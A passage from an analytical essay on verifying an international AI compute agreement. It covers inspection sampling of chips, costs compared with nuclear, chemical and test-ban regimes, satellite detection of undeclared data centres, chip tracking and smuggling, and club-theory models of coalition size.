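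Suppose that k of a member's C chips took part in the run. A randomly chosen chip misses the run with probability 1 − k/C, and s chips all miss it with probability (1 − k/C)^s. For a chance p of catching the run, the inspector therefore needs

s = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − k/C)

If 1% of the chips took part, 230 checks give a 90% chance of detection, 299 give 95% and 459 give 99%. These numbers are the same for 100,000 chips as for 10 million, because only the share matters. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026) applies the same reasoning to warheads hidden among satellites. It describes random sampling as the basis of most verification regimes, including that of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites.

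A compute threshold sets the size of a forbidden run, not its share of a member's chip stock. If the run needs 1,000 chips and the member has 10 million, only 0.01% of the chips took part, and a 90% chance of detection requires checking about 23,000 randomly chosen chips. With a fixed threshold, the required sample grows in proportion to the stock. It stays the same size only if the runs that members want to catch grow as fast as the stock.

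Shavit's full formula also allows for the length of the run and for chips that happen to have saved no hash:

s ≥ [ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (H / (a·T·C)) × (1 − e^(−f·Tₘ)))] × Tₘ/T

Here H is the threshold in FLOP, a is now the number of operations a chip performs in a day, T is the length of the run in days, Tₘ is the length of each inspection round in days, and f is the average number of hashes a chip saves per day. The run needs H/(a·T) chips. Shavit assumes that each chip saves a hash every ten days on average and that rounds last 30 days, so about 95% of the chips involved carry evidence by the end of a round. An operator who stretches out the run needs fewer chips but faces more rounds of inspection, so the delay barely helps.

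For a large stock of chips and a 90% chance of detection, the number of checks needed each year is about 2.4 times the number of threshold-sized runs the whole stock could complete in a year. The table applies this formula to the world's 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, treating each as one chip running at the illustrative speed used earlier.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Chips needed for a year-long run | Checks a year | Inspectors, at 1,000 checks each |
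|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 32 | 1.5 million | 1,530 |
| 10²⁵ | 317 | 153,000 | 153 |
| 10²⁶ | 3,171 | 15,300 | 15 |

The rate of 1,000 checks per inspector comes from Shavit. His guarantee covers only training runs of at least twice the threshold, so catching a run that just exceeds it would take twice as many checks. At the MIRI proposal's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, inspectors would examine almost 8% of the world's chips every year. If the number of chips tripled again, they would need 4.6 million checks.

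A new member with 10% of the compute would add about 10% to the checks. Members could not avoid detection by splitting a forbidden training run among themselves, as long as inspectors sampled all of them at the same rate and shared their findings.

Shavit left open how to handle older chips, many of which lack the necessary security features, and how inspectors could easily tell training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. Later designs still use random sampling but take their evidence from other sources. Cankaya and colleagues sample traffic records instead of chips. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would detect this with 96% probability, however much traffic there was. As before, the sample can stay small because it is designed to detect a fixed share of false records, so at a site ten times as large, the same 0.1% could hide ten times as much work.

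### What inspectors might learn

States will not sign an arms control agreement unless they can inspect each other closely enough to detect cheating, but those inspections may also show a rival where they are weak. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman put this tradeoff at the centre of their explanation in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). An agreement is possible only if some form of inspection reveals enough about compliance without revealing too much about everything else.

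For AI, the secrets include models, training data and algorithms, but also simpler facts. The UN Scientific Advisory Board considers the trade-off most acute where basic information, such as the location or capacity of computers, could reveal something strategically sensitive. A military planner would like to know which buildings hold a rival's best chips, and a competitor could use the same information to estimate when the next model will be ready.

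The Chemical Weapons Convention lets states cover sensitive equipment and log off computers during certain inspections to protect secrets. This works when the inspector can look for a forbidden chemical without seeing the covered equipment. But in a data centre, the training run the inspector has to check may itself be secret.

*Confidential verification* tries to give the verifier an answer without the underlying data. In Cankaya and colleagues' design, the verifier receives only hashes, and the operator can watch the cable carrying them to confirm that nothing else gets through. If each hash covered a single *token*, the word or piece of a word that a language model produces at each step, the verifier could compute the hashes of all 200,000 or so possible tokens in advance and use them to read the model's output. Cankaya and colleagues therefore propose that each hash cover at least ten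 tokens.

Some recent chips also offer *confidential computing*, which lets two parties run agreed code on private inputs and see only the result. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that this is probably not secure against every state. The Board suggests neutral data centres, built and guarded jointly, for the most sensitive work.

These methods could greatly reduce the exposure of models and data, if they survive serious attempts to break them. They do much less to hide a site's location or size, since inspectors have to know both. They also swap losses that grow with membership for a cost that members largely share. Suppose a system costs $20 million a year and prevents 80% of the losses from exposed secrets. At the earlier $0.5 million per exposure, it would prevent less than $1 million in losses for two members, but $36 million for ten. The United States and China would surely value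 keeping their secrets from each other at far more than $0.5 million per exposure, so the system might pay for itself with those two alone.

### What nuclear and chemical inspections cost

In 2023 the IAEA drew conclusions for 189 states after more than 3,000 inspections and other field activities at over 1,300 sites. Its inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field, according to NEI Magazine. That averages about eleven days per site. In 2024 the IAEA covered 190 states and again reported more than 3,000 activities at over 1,300 sites. Adding one state did not visibly change the amount of field work, which is consistent with a cost that depends mainly on the number of sites.

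The International Atomic Energy Agency has a budget of €384 million, around 2,500 employees and 350 inspectors, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety*. The budget also pays for work on nuclear power, medicine and safety, so it overstates the cost of inspections. Even so, it comes to only about €2 million per inspected state and less than €300,000 per site.

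These figures make Shavit's estimate look optimistic. He calculated that 232 inspectors could catch runs of 10²⁵ FLOP among 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and compared this with the 280 inspectors the IAEA had in 2021. But 350 inspectors who spend 14,000 days in the field average 40 days each. To check 1,000 chips a year at that rate, an inspector would have to examine 25 on every field day. That seems possible if the chips are in one place, but much less so if they are spread over several buildings. Inspectors also make up only about a seventh of the IAEA's staff.

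Governments held the IAEA's budget to roughly zero growth after inflation from the mid-1980s until 2003, even as its duties grew. More recently, the agency revised its inspection plans for 45 states. Its *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) explains that this work had to stay within existing resources. The agency now estimates how long each state would need to obtain material for a weapon and concentrates on the routes that would take two years or less. For almost all of these states, the expected number of field visits stayed the same or fell.

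States with very little nuclear material can sign a *small quantities protocol*, which suspends many of the usual procedures. In June 2025, 99 of the 191 states with inspection agreements had one in force. Thirteen of them still used the original text, which suspends both the requirement for an initial report on nuclear material and the agency's right to verify. The agency concluded that it could no longer vouch for those states. A revised text, in force for the other 86, restores some of what the original suspended. The exemption can also end, as it did for Saudi Arabia in the year to June 2025.

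A compute agreement could copy this arrangement for any member whose chips could not complete a forbidden training run within a year. At a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, that would exempt countries with fewer than about 3,200 H100-equivalents from most checks. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit would be about 32, so almost any country with an AI data centre would need full inspection. Scher and Thiergart also warn that several small sites could train a model together, so the verifier would still need to count chips occasionally, and perhaps have some control over connections between countries.

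The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons is smaller than the IAEA and has had a different workload. It has 193 member states, but for its first quarter-century its inspectors spent much of their time watching the destruction of stockpiles that only eight members had declared. That task ended in July 2023, when the United States destroyed the last of its stockpile. Here too, a few members accounted for much of the work, but the chemical stockpiles shrank over time, whereas an agreement that only monitored compute would have to track a stock that grows every year.

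A more serious weakness of the nuclear comparison is that the IAEA does most of its work in states without nuclear weapons. The five nuclear-armed states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises accept inspection only on terms they have volunteered. A compute agreement would need its most thorough inspections in the United States and China, the two members with the most to hide and the most power to refuse. Searching for undeclared sites would cost extra.

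A member can also stop cooperating after it joins. The IAEA could draw no conclusion for 2025 about nuclear material that Iran had previously declared at several facilities, according to a European Union statement published by the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service. Iran's agreement was still in force, so a count of members would have shown no change.

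## What it costs to find undeclared compute and watch non-members

Inspectors could count every chip at a member's declared sites and still miss a site the member left off its list. Countries outside the agreement provide no list. Searching for undeclared compute also costs money, but unlike the cost of inspecting declared sites, the cost of searching can fall when another country joins.

### What a new member changes

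When a country joins, it files declarations, so the other members no longer have to estimate its chip count from outside. It can also let inspectors into suspicious buildings. Baker and colleagues think satellite images, news reports and social media posts are especially useful when inspectors can follow them up with a visit. They also suggest asking the companies that equip data centres for their documents, since data centres need many specialised components besides chips.

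A new member's records can also help to check other countries. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with the smuggling of more than $3 billion worth of chips. Anyone can compare such trade statistics, but if both countries were members, a verifier could ask each for the shipping documents behind the totals.

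When a country joins the agreement, the verifier has to start searching it for undeclared sites. A rough estimate of how many chips the country had may have been enough before, because those chips broke no rule. Now the other members want to be confident that the country is hiding nothing, which takes more evidence.

Suppose that N countries have relevant chips and n of them are members. Let u be the yearly cost of searching a member for undeclared sites and w the cost of watching a non-member from outside. Then

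search cost = n × u + (N − n) × w

and each newcomer changes the total by u − w. With 40 countries, u at $2 million and w at $5 million (all invented), two founders would spend $194 million a year, or $97 million each. Twenty members would spend $140 million, or $7 million each. If searching a member cost $6 million instead, the total would rise from $202 million to $220 million, but each member's share would still fall from $101 million to $11 million.

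The newcomer's full marginal cost also includes M, the cost of verifying what it declares:

full marginal cost = M + u − w

The country with ten sites in the earlier example had an M of $13 million, so with u at $2 million and w at $5 million, its joining would add a net $10 million to the coalition's total spending. A new member lowers that total only if w is greater than M + u, which is most likely for a secretive country with few sites to inspect. Open countries are cheaper to watch from outside. In the United States, for example, companies usually need air-quality permits for backup generators, and local governments often publish the permits online.

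The formula assumes that all non-members cost the same to watch, but open and cooperative countries will probably join first. The remaining non-members would then be the most expensive to watch, so the total cost would fall more slowly than in the example.

### Three tasks and eight proposals

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any computing capacity large enough to violate an agreement must be under that agreement's control. They divide enforcement into three tasks. *Preventing escape* means ensuring that nobody uses monitored chips for a violation. *Preventing uncontrolled acquisition* means ensuring that every new chip goes to a monitored site. *Detecting hidden capacity* means finding existing undeclared chips.

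Koopmanschap and Barten use these tasks to compare eight proposals. Four describe a whole agreement: the MIRI draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025), *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues (2025), and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025). The other four focus on verification: the reports by Scher and Thiergart and by Baker and colleagues, *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* by Wasil and colleagues (2024), and *Verification for International AI Governance* by Harack and colleagues (2025). The table shows how many kinds of measure each proposal includes, with the number that Koopmanschap and Barten distinguish in brackets.

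| Proposal | Ceiling on training (FLOP) | Preventing escape (15) | Preventing acquisition (11) | Detecting hidden capacity (8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | 11 | 9 | 6 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Scher and Thiergart | none given | 11 | 6 | 7 |
| Baker and colleagues | none given | 7 | 3 | 5 |
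| Wasil and colleagues | none given | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Harack and colleagues | none given | 9 | 3 | 5 |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the proposals pay most attention to preventing escape. The counts of measures are weak evidence for this, because they depend on how finely the two authors divided each task, and one strong measure may be worth more than several weak ones. The two counts of zero are more informative. Al Ramiah and colleagues and Aguirre would cap training, but the comparison lists no measure in either proposal for finding an undeclared site.

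The first two tasks each have a crude fallback. If inspectors cannot tell what a monitored site is doing, they can have its power cut, and if the parties cannot track new chips, they can stop production. Both fallbacks still work when the compute needed for a violation falls, although members would have to monitor more actors and pay more to do so. But inspectors cannot have the power cut at a site they have not found, and smaller sites are harder to find, so Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection of undeclared sites to fail first.

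### How small a site a satellite can find

Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts (MW), enough to power roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. The figure comes only from an automated classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025, which recognised every data centre above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four smaller ones. They acknowledge that this is thin evidence and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

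Cooling equipment is the main visible sign of an undeclared data centre. A 10 MW data centre needs far more of it than most buildings of its size. At 1 MW, the equipment resembles that of a hospital or hotel, and at 0.1 MW, nothing on the outside identifies the site. The table shows how much computing sites of different sizes could do, assuming an illustrative speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip.

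| H100-equivalents | Power | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP | Satellite detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 28 hours | 4 months | mostly works |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 12 days | 3 years | much harder |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 4 months | 32 years | infeasible |

Satellites could find most single sites that matter under a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, but not under the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP. That draft would also monitor clusters of as few as 16 H100s, about 600 times smaller than the satellite detection limit. This assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out undiscovered sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

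The number of buildings to check also grows as the minimum size of concern falls. In *Compute at Scale* (2023), Pilz and Heim estimated that there were between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 MW. If it cost $20,000 to rule out one building (an invented figure), checking 1,000 would cost $20 million and checking 20,000 would cost $400 million, close to the IAEA's annual budget. Most of these checks would find no AI chips. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that over 80% of data-centre power went to non-AI computing.

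Membership gives the verifier more ways to search. Satellites need no permission, but survey aircraft need access to a country's airspace, and checking for unusual power use requires electricity companies' records. Small sites are still hard to identify with either method, because aircraft, like satellites, see only the outside of a building, and a steady load of 1 MW could come from a refrigerated warehouse. A member's most useful contributions here may be sales records, building permits and protection for whistleblowers. Even these become less informative as sites shrink, because smaller sites employ fewer people and generate less paperwork.

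The sites that satellites struggle to find will also hold more computing power over time. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computation chips perform per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, a 10 MW site would go from holding the equivalent of 10,000 H100s to about 65,000 in four years, and it would be no easier for a satellite to find.

### Chips with a known owner and chips with a known location

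Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. The other 4.5 million belong to Chinese companies and to smaller or unknown owners, so Koopmanschap and Barten infer that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

Epoch AI's documents support the totals, which are in H100-equivalents rather than physical chips, but they don't support the word "traced". Epoch did not follow individual chips. Its *Methodology* for the ownership data explains that it started from manufacturers' revenue, divided the chips among buyers using company statements and analysts' estimates, and put the remainder in a category called "Other". This remainder can change even when no chips move. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that a correction to Oracle's figures in April 2026 removed about a million H100-equivalents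 from "Other".

A verifier can know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten say that Epoch AI has located sites housing 15% of the chips, a figure from Epoch's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which covered 13 large American sites when the world had about 15 million H100-equivalents. According to Epoch's *Methodology* for the data centres, the database covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI compute by 3 December 2026, with a range of 30% to 79%.

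This is encouraging for a small organisation with no right to enter the buildings. Epoch finds sites through news reports, permits and satellite images, and prioritises large ones, so much of the missing 54% is probably just compute it has not catalogued. But it warns that it may be missing many sites below 100 MW, which is ten times Koopmanschap and Barten's limit. A satellite image may be clear enough to identify a 10 MW site, but someone must first know where to look.

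### Tracking chips from the factory

A verifier who follows every new chip from the factory to a monitored site has much less to search for later. Koopmanschap and Barten propose recording each chip through fabrication, testing, packaging and installation. Members would normally refuse to let chips or chipmaking machines leave the agreement's control. If this worked, the search for hidden capacity would be a one-time task, limited to chips made before tracking began.

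Monitoring chip production would also concentrate the work in a few countries and leave other members with less to search for. Scher and Thiergart put the number of fabrication plants needed for AI chips at fewer than 20, and the MIRI Technical Governance Team says that TSMC makes almost all the processors in only a couple of them. Taiwan is therefore the most important member for this purpose. South Korea and the United States could report shipments of high-bandwidth memory, which would reveal whether someone was assembling more chips than they declared. The Netherlands could make sure that ASML's machines did not go to an untracked plant. China would have to open its own plants, or members would have to estimate their output from outside.

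According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If the world's stock grew at that rate, chips made before tracking began would be 40% of it after one year and 16% after two. A million older H100-equivalents with no known owner would fall from 5% of the stock at the end of 2025 to 0.8% two years later. If the value of coverage is proportional to the share of compute covered, members could soon stop worrying about these chips, but in the weakest-link case the chips would remain dangerous until they wore out or became obsolete.

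Under American export controls, which don't track each chip, smugglers are thought to have brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about 3% of the world's stock. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) adds up public allegations covering nearly 300,000, then estimates how many went unnoticed. Its central assumption is that a quarter of the diverted chips came to light, but it gives a plausible range of 10% to 80%. A coalition would face the same difficulty, since it couldn't infer from the chips it found how many it had missed.

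One of these cases resembles the hypothetical state whose declaration was 4,000 chips short. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, according to reporting that Epoch cites, but Nvidia counted the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has proved in court where the other 50,000 or so went. If a registry had linked each processor to a site, a verifier could at least have asked about specific missing chips.

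### A network that detects tests everywhere

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is much easier to monitor, because instruments in other countries can detect a nuclear explosion. Its monitoring network picks up shock waves in the ground, sound in the oceans and very low-frequency sound in the air, and samples the atmosphere for radioactive particles and gases. The treaty's organisation, CTBTO (2026), says the network has detected all of North Korea's declared nuclear tests, although North Korea has never signed the treaty, which is still not in force.

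The plan provides for 337 facilities: 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories. By June 2025, 301 of the stations were in place and 292 were certified (CTBTO, 2025). The organisation has nearly 300 staff and spends about $130 million a year, which also pays for preparing on-site inspections and promoting the treaty. Its annual overview describes keeping the stations running over the long term as a central focus (CTBTO, 2026).

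With 188 signatories, that budget averages about $700,000 per country. If only two countries had signed, a network of the same size would have cost them $65 million each and detected the same explosions. In the search formula, u and w are practically equal here. Another signature spreads the cost over more countries, but it doesn't lower the total or improve detection much.

AI data centres give off no distinctive signal that can be detected from far away. They use electricity and produce heat, but so do factories and ordinary data centres. The data traffic that distinguishes a large training run passes between chips inside the site. Instruments can pick up vibrations from cooling machinery, but Koopmanschap and Barten note that they have to be near the building, so they can help confirm a suspicion about a site but can't be used to search a country. A compute coalition would therefore still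 have to watch each non-member separately, even if it had a global network of monitoring stations.

### Who pays to watch the non-members

The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that finding undeclared compute and monitoring non-members burdens the first members most, because they have the most outsiders to watch and the fewest partners to share the cost. It expects small countries to be the most hesitant, since the expense is large relative to their economies and they have little intelligence capacity of their own.

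The first part of the argument is right if watching each outsider costs roughly the same. In the example with 40 countries, each of two founders paid almost fourteen times as much as each of twenty members. But the team gives no figures, and part of the cost isn't new, because the United States and China would presumably watch each other's AI projects, and those of other countries, even without an agreement.

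Whether the cost deters small countries depends mostly on how the coalition divides it. Suppose a country with 0.1% of the world's compute joined the United States and China, and the three spent $191 million a year on searching. An equal share would be about $64 million, which could keep a small country out. If members paid in proportion to their compute, the small country's share would be about $230,000. The team proposes something similar, with the founders doing much of the early monitoring and richer members helping poorer ones with the costs. This would be a small concession for the founders, who would have to pay nearly all of the $191 million anyway. But it gives small countries a reason to delay joining if they expect the founders to do the expensive work first.

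Money would not enable a small country to monitor non-members on its own. The MIRI draft would have members share intelligence and would allow challenge inspections within 24 hours, but a country without satellites or spies would still depend on what the United States and China chose to share. By contrast, all signatories of the nuclear test-ban treaty have access to the same data, including the raw measurements, and learn of a suspected explosion within hours.

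A compute coalition could copy part of this by buying satellite images for a shared office. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch publishes its methods and that the research firm SemiAnalysis already sells analysis based partly on such images. The office could give small members an independent check on large sites, but to check sites much below 10 MW, they would still need the larger members' intelligence or access to the country concerned.

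## At what size the coalition's net benefit stops rising

A coalition gains from admitting another candidate as long as the safety the candidate adds, plus the money saved by no longer watching it from outside, exceeds the costs it brings. The rule is

added coverage value + w > M + u + r + d

As before, M, u and w are the costs of verifying the candidate's declarations, searching it for undeclared sites and watching it from outside. r is the candidate's cost of following the rules, and d is the extra cost of reaching decisions with one more member government.

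The costs of admitting a country depend mostly on that country, but the value it adds also depends on which countries are already members. A country that isn't worth admitting today may therefore be worth admitting after others have joined.

### Clubs and crowding

In *An Economic Theory of Clubs*, the economist James Buchanan (1965) asked how many people should share a swimming pool. A larger club splits the cost among more members, but each has less room to swim. He concluded that a club is the right size for a member when the crowding from one more person would harm him as much as the lower dues would benefit him. As an invented example, suppose a pool costs $10,000 a year and each extra member makes it worth $4 a year less to every other member. The fiftieth member lowers each person's dues by $4.08 and the fifty-first by only $3.92, so the club should stop at fifty.

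Safety doesn't get crowded in this way. If an agreement prevents a dangerous training run, protecting a hundredth country doesn't make the other ninety-nine less safe. Buchanan found that any finite group is too small for such a good, because newcomers take nothing from existing members and would presumably pay something towards the cost. By this reasoning alone, a compute agreement should admit every country. The crowding comes only from verification and decision-making.

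Club theory also fits compute agreements badly because it assumes that non-members can be excluded from the benefits, as a fence excludes them from a swimming pool. A country outside a compute agreement still benefits if the agreement prevents a catastrophe. Buchanan's diagrams assume that all members are alike, but countries differ enormously in how much compute they hold.

Buchanan might also have objected to measuring a whole coalition's safety with a single number. According to Marciano (2021), in *Retrospectives*, he developed the idea of clubs for a kind of economics in which outside observers cannot know people's preferences and each person pays exactly as much as he wants to for a shared good. The example below uses a single number anyway, because the peak in net benefit cannot be calculated without one.

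### Ten candidates

In this invented example, ten candidates hold 60, 20, 6, 4, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1% of the relevant compute and join in that order. Full coverage is worth 100 to the coalition. The shared cost is 10, and each member adds 3 plus 0.1 for every percentage point of compute it holds. These costs include compliance. The verifier can confirm everything the members declare.

The table shows the net benefit under two assumptions about how value depends on coverage. In the first, value is proportional to coverage. In the second, value is 100 times the fourth power of coverage, so it stays low until coverage is nearly complete, which resembles the weakest-link case.

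| Members | Coverage | Total cost | Net benefit, proportional value | Net benefit, fourth-power value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 19.0 | 41.0 | −6.0 |
| 2 | 80% | 24.0 | 56.0 | 17.0 |
| 3 | 86% | 27.6 | 58.4 | 27.1 |
| 4 | 90% | 31.0 | 59.0 | 34.6 |
| 5 | 93% | 34.3 | 58.7 | 40.5 |
| 6 | 95% | 37.5 | 57.5 | 44.0 |
| 7 | 97% | 40.7 | 56.3 | 47.8 |
| 8 | 98% | 43.8 | 54.2 | 48.4 |
| 9 | 99% | 46.9 | 52.1 | 49.2 |
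| 10 | 100% | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

If value is proportional to compute share, a member with s percent of the compute adds 0.9 × s − 3, so it raises the coalition's net benefit only if it holds more than about 3.3%. The fourth member, with 4%, adds 0.6, and the fifth, with 3%, subtracts 0.3. Net benefit therefore peaks at four members, although admitting a fifth would reduce it only slightly.

If value rises with the fourth power of coverage, the largest holder would lose 6 by acting alone, because 60% coverage removes only 13% of the risk. Every candidate after that is worth admitting, including the last three with 1% each, but only because the others are already members. If a country with 1% applied when the coalition had just its two founders, it would add 2.1 in value and 3.1 in cost. Its added value wouldn't cover its added cost until coverage reached about 91%. A coalition that judged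 each applicant only by what it added when it applied could therefore turn away countries it would later want.

In the threshold case, where 80% coverage yields the full value of 100, two members would be enough. Their net benefit would be 76, and any further members would add costs without adding value.

Nobody knows which of these shapes is closest to the truth. If members are unsure whether value is proportional or follows the fourth power, seven is a reasonable compromise in this example. Net benefit would be 2.7 below its maximum if value is proportional and 2.2 below if it follows the fourth power. A coalition of four would fall 15.4 short of the maximum under the fourth-power curve, and a coalition of all ten would fall 9 short if value is proportional.

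### Cheaper outsiders and cheaper members

The example so far leaves out the cost of watching non-members. Suppose this costs the coalition 1 for each candidate that stays outside, which it saves when the candidate joins. If value is proportional to compute, admitting a candidate then raises net benefit only if it holds more than about 2.2% of the compute. The fifth candidate is now worth admitting, but the sixth, with 2%, is not. Net benefit peaks at 53.7 with five members, which is lower than the earlier 59 because the coalition still has to watch the five countries outside.

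Reducing the fixed charge for small holders makes a bigger difference. If each of the six candidates with 3% or less costs 0.5 plus 0.1 per percentage point, even a country with 1% adds 0.4 to the net benefit under proportional value. All ten candidates are then worth admitting, and the net benefit rises to 65.

The coalition would have to make this saving without verifying much less compute. If the verifier could verify only a fraction q of a small member's compute, a country with 1% of the total would add q in value and 0.6 in cost, so it would be worth admitting only if q were above 60%. A simplified inspection that missed half the chips would not meet that threshold.

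Exempting small holders altogether would not help much here, because even 1% of the world's compute is far above the limits in existing proposals. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare require a licence or monitoring for chips whose combined processing speed exceeds a limit. Miotti and colleagues set the limit at 10¹⁷ operations a second and Aguirre sets it at 10¹⁸, equivalent to about 100 and 1,000 chips at the illustrative speed used earlier. The lower charge would therefore have to come from cheaper methods, such as remote location checks.

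### The cost of reaching decisions

More members also make it harder to agree on anything. Suppose bargaining between each pair of members reduces the coalition's net benefit by 0.1 a year. Four members form six pairs and ten form 45. The tenth member adds nine of those pairs, which reduces net benefit by 0.9. The peak stays at four members with proportional value but moves from ten to seven with fourth-power value, because the last three candidates each added less than 0.9 before bargaining was counted.

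A single treaty for all members avoids separate negotiations between each pair of states. However, Thompson and Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, describe multilateral agreements as wasteful in incentives, because they offer every state the same terms whatever its cost of complying. Bilateral agreements can fit each state better but require many more negotiations. A compute coalition could combine the two by setting common rules on what members must declare and negotiating separate agreements on how inspectors enter each member's sites.

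Voting rules matter most when a decision is urgent. If each member has an independent 95% chance of supporting a proposal, the chance of unanimous support is 90% with two members, 60% with ten and 8% with fifty. Governments don't decide independently, so these figures are only a rough guide. Still, if a coalition needed unanimity to order a challenge inspection, its response window could easily close before the inspectors set out.

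The obvious remedy is to let some members decide for the rest, as the small Executive Council in the MIRI draft would. This keeps d close to zero for most newcomers but gives them less reason to join, because they would be accepting inspections under rules they could hardly influence.

In *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (2001), Barbara Koremenos, Charles Lipson and Duncan Snidal treated international institutions as choices states make to solve particular problems. They conjectured that as more states take part, a central body does more of the work, each state has less control and the institution becomes less flexible. They also expected control to be more unequal where contributions are more unequal, and membership to be more restrictive where enforcement is harder.

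The MIRI draft fits the conjecture about control, since the two countries with the most compute would lead the council. It conflicts with the conjecture about membership, because it seeks nearly universal membership even though enforcement would be extremely hard. This may be sensible in the weakest-link case, but it accepts an enforcement problem that, on this theory, states usually avoid by keeping the group small. The case studies published with the conjectures covered only a handful of institutions, too few to show how generally the conjectures hold.

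### Depth against breadth

A larger coalition may also end up with weaker rules. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1998 that agreements that start small and admit others later tend to end up requiring more of their members than agreements that start large. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, illustrates their reasoning with eleven states ordered from most to least cooperative. If all eleven vote on one common policy, the sixth state's preference wins because it is in the middle. If only the five most cooperative states join, the third state's preference wins and the policy is stricter.

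The same could happen with a ceiling on training compute. Suppose five governments prefer ceilings of 10²⁴, 10²⁴, 10²⁵, 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP. A majority vote would set the ceiling at 10²⁵. If the last two governments stayed out, the vote would set it at 10²⁴, which is ten times stricter, but those two would then have no ceiling.

Gilligan showed that the trade-off between broad membership and deep commitments depends on the assumption that every member must adopt the same policy. In his model, one state proposes a treaty that may set a different limit for each member, and the others accept or reject it. In his example of five polluting states, four would each emit 1 unit without a treaty and the fifth would emit 2. A treaty among all five reduces total pollution from 6 units to about 2.2. The fifth state still emits 1.34, but the other four cut their combined emissions to about 0.84. If the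 fifth state is left out, it emits 2 and the other four emit almost 1.5 between them. The smaller treaty therefore requires shallower cuts from its members, because the four can demand more of each other when the fifth reduces its emissions in return.

This result comes partly from Gilligan's assumption that any state invited to join can block the treaty for that round by refusing, so no state can stay out and benefit from what the others do. In the example, the fifth state would be better off if the other four went ahead without it.

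His way of avoiding the trade-off carries over only partly to compute. Inspections and budget contributions can easily differ between members. A ceiling on training is much harder to vary if members fear being overtaken, because neither the United States nor China would readily let the other train larger models. All four proposals that include a ceiling set the same one for every member. An agreement that limits training is therefore more likely to face the trade-off than one that only monitors it.

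Members should probably not choose their own level of secrecy, either. *Data Sharing with Endogenous Choices over Differential Privacy Levels* (Bassily, Donahue and colleagues, 2026) models organisations that pool sensitive data and can add random noise to protect it. When each participant chose whether to join and how much noise to add, the result was far worse than the best possible, because participants protected their own data and ignored the harm to the shared estimate. When a central designer set one noise level for everyone and participants chose only whether to join, the result was within a constant factor of the best possible. This is compatible with Gilligan, whose states negotiate their different obligations as a package. However, the model differs from a compute agreement in that only participants receive the pooled estimate, whereas outsiders also benefit from safety.

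The evidence from existing agreements is mixed. The original six members of the European Community kept out countries that wanted less integration. But the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade started in 1947 with 23 members, about 60% of the market economies at the time, and Gilligan found no sign that its founders worried about excluding protectionist countries. India, one of the most protectionist, joined in 1948. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals came into force in 1989 with 29 states and the European Community, which together accounted for 82% of the world's consumption of these chemicals. The United States and China together hold the same share of AI compute, so a compute agreement could start with equal coverage and far fewer members.

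These histories can't separate the effect of size from other differences between the agreements. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, tested for a trade-off between depth and participation in more than 200 global environmental treaties. They argue that a single scale of depth is too simple, so they examine treaty features separately. More specific obligations were associated with lower participation, but monitoring and enforcement provisions were not. Treaties that offered assistance or a way to settle disputes attracted more countries.

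The finding about monitoring is somewhat encouraging for a compute agreement, but environmental treaties rely largely on countries' own reports, and reporting emissions doesn't put military secrets at risk. Governments that tolerate this kind of monitoring might still refuse to let inspectors into their best data centres.

Timing may also matter. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that a group of states faces this trade-off when it concludes its first trade agreement, because a large group has more varied preferences, but they expect the trade-off to disappear in later agreements. If the same is true of compute agreements, the United States and China would do best to settle the strictest rules before inviting others, as Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would recommend. The theoretical paper *A dynamic analysis of international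 environmental agreements under partial cooperation* also finds that a coalition can start small and grow large over time.

### Why the peak does not predict who joins

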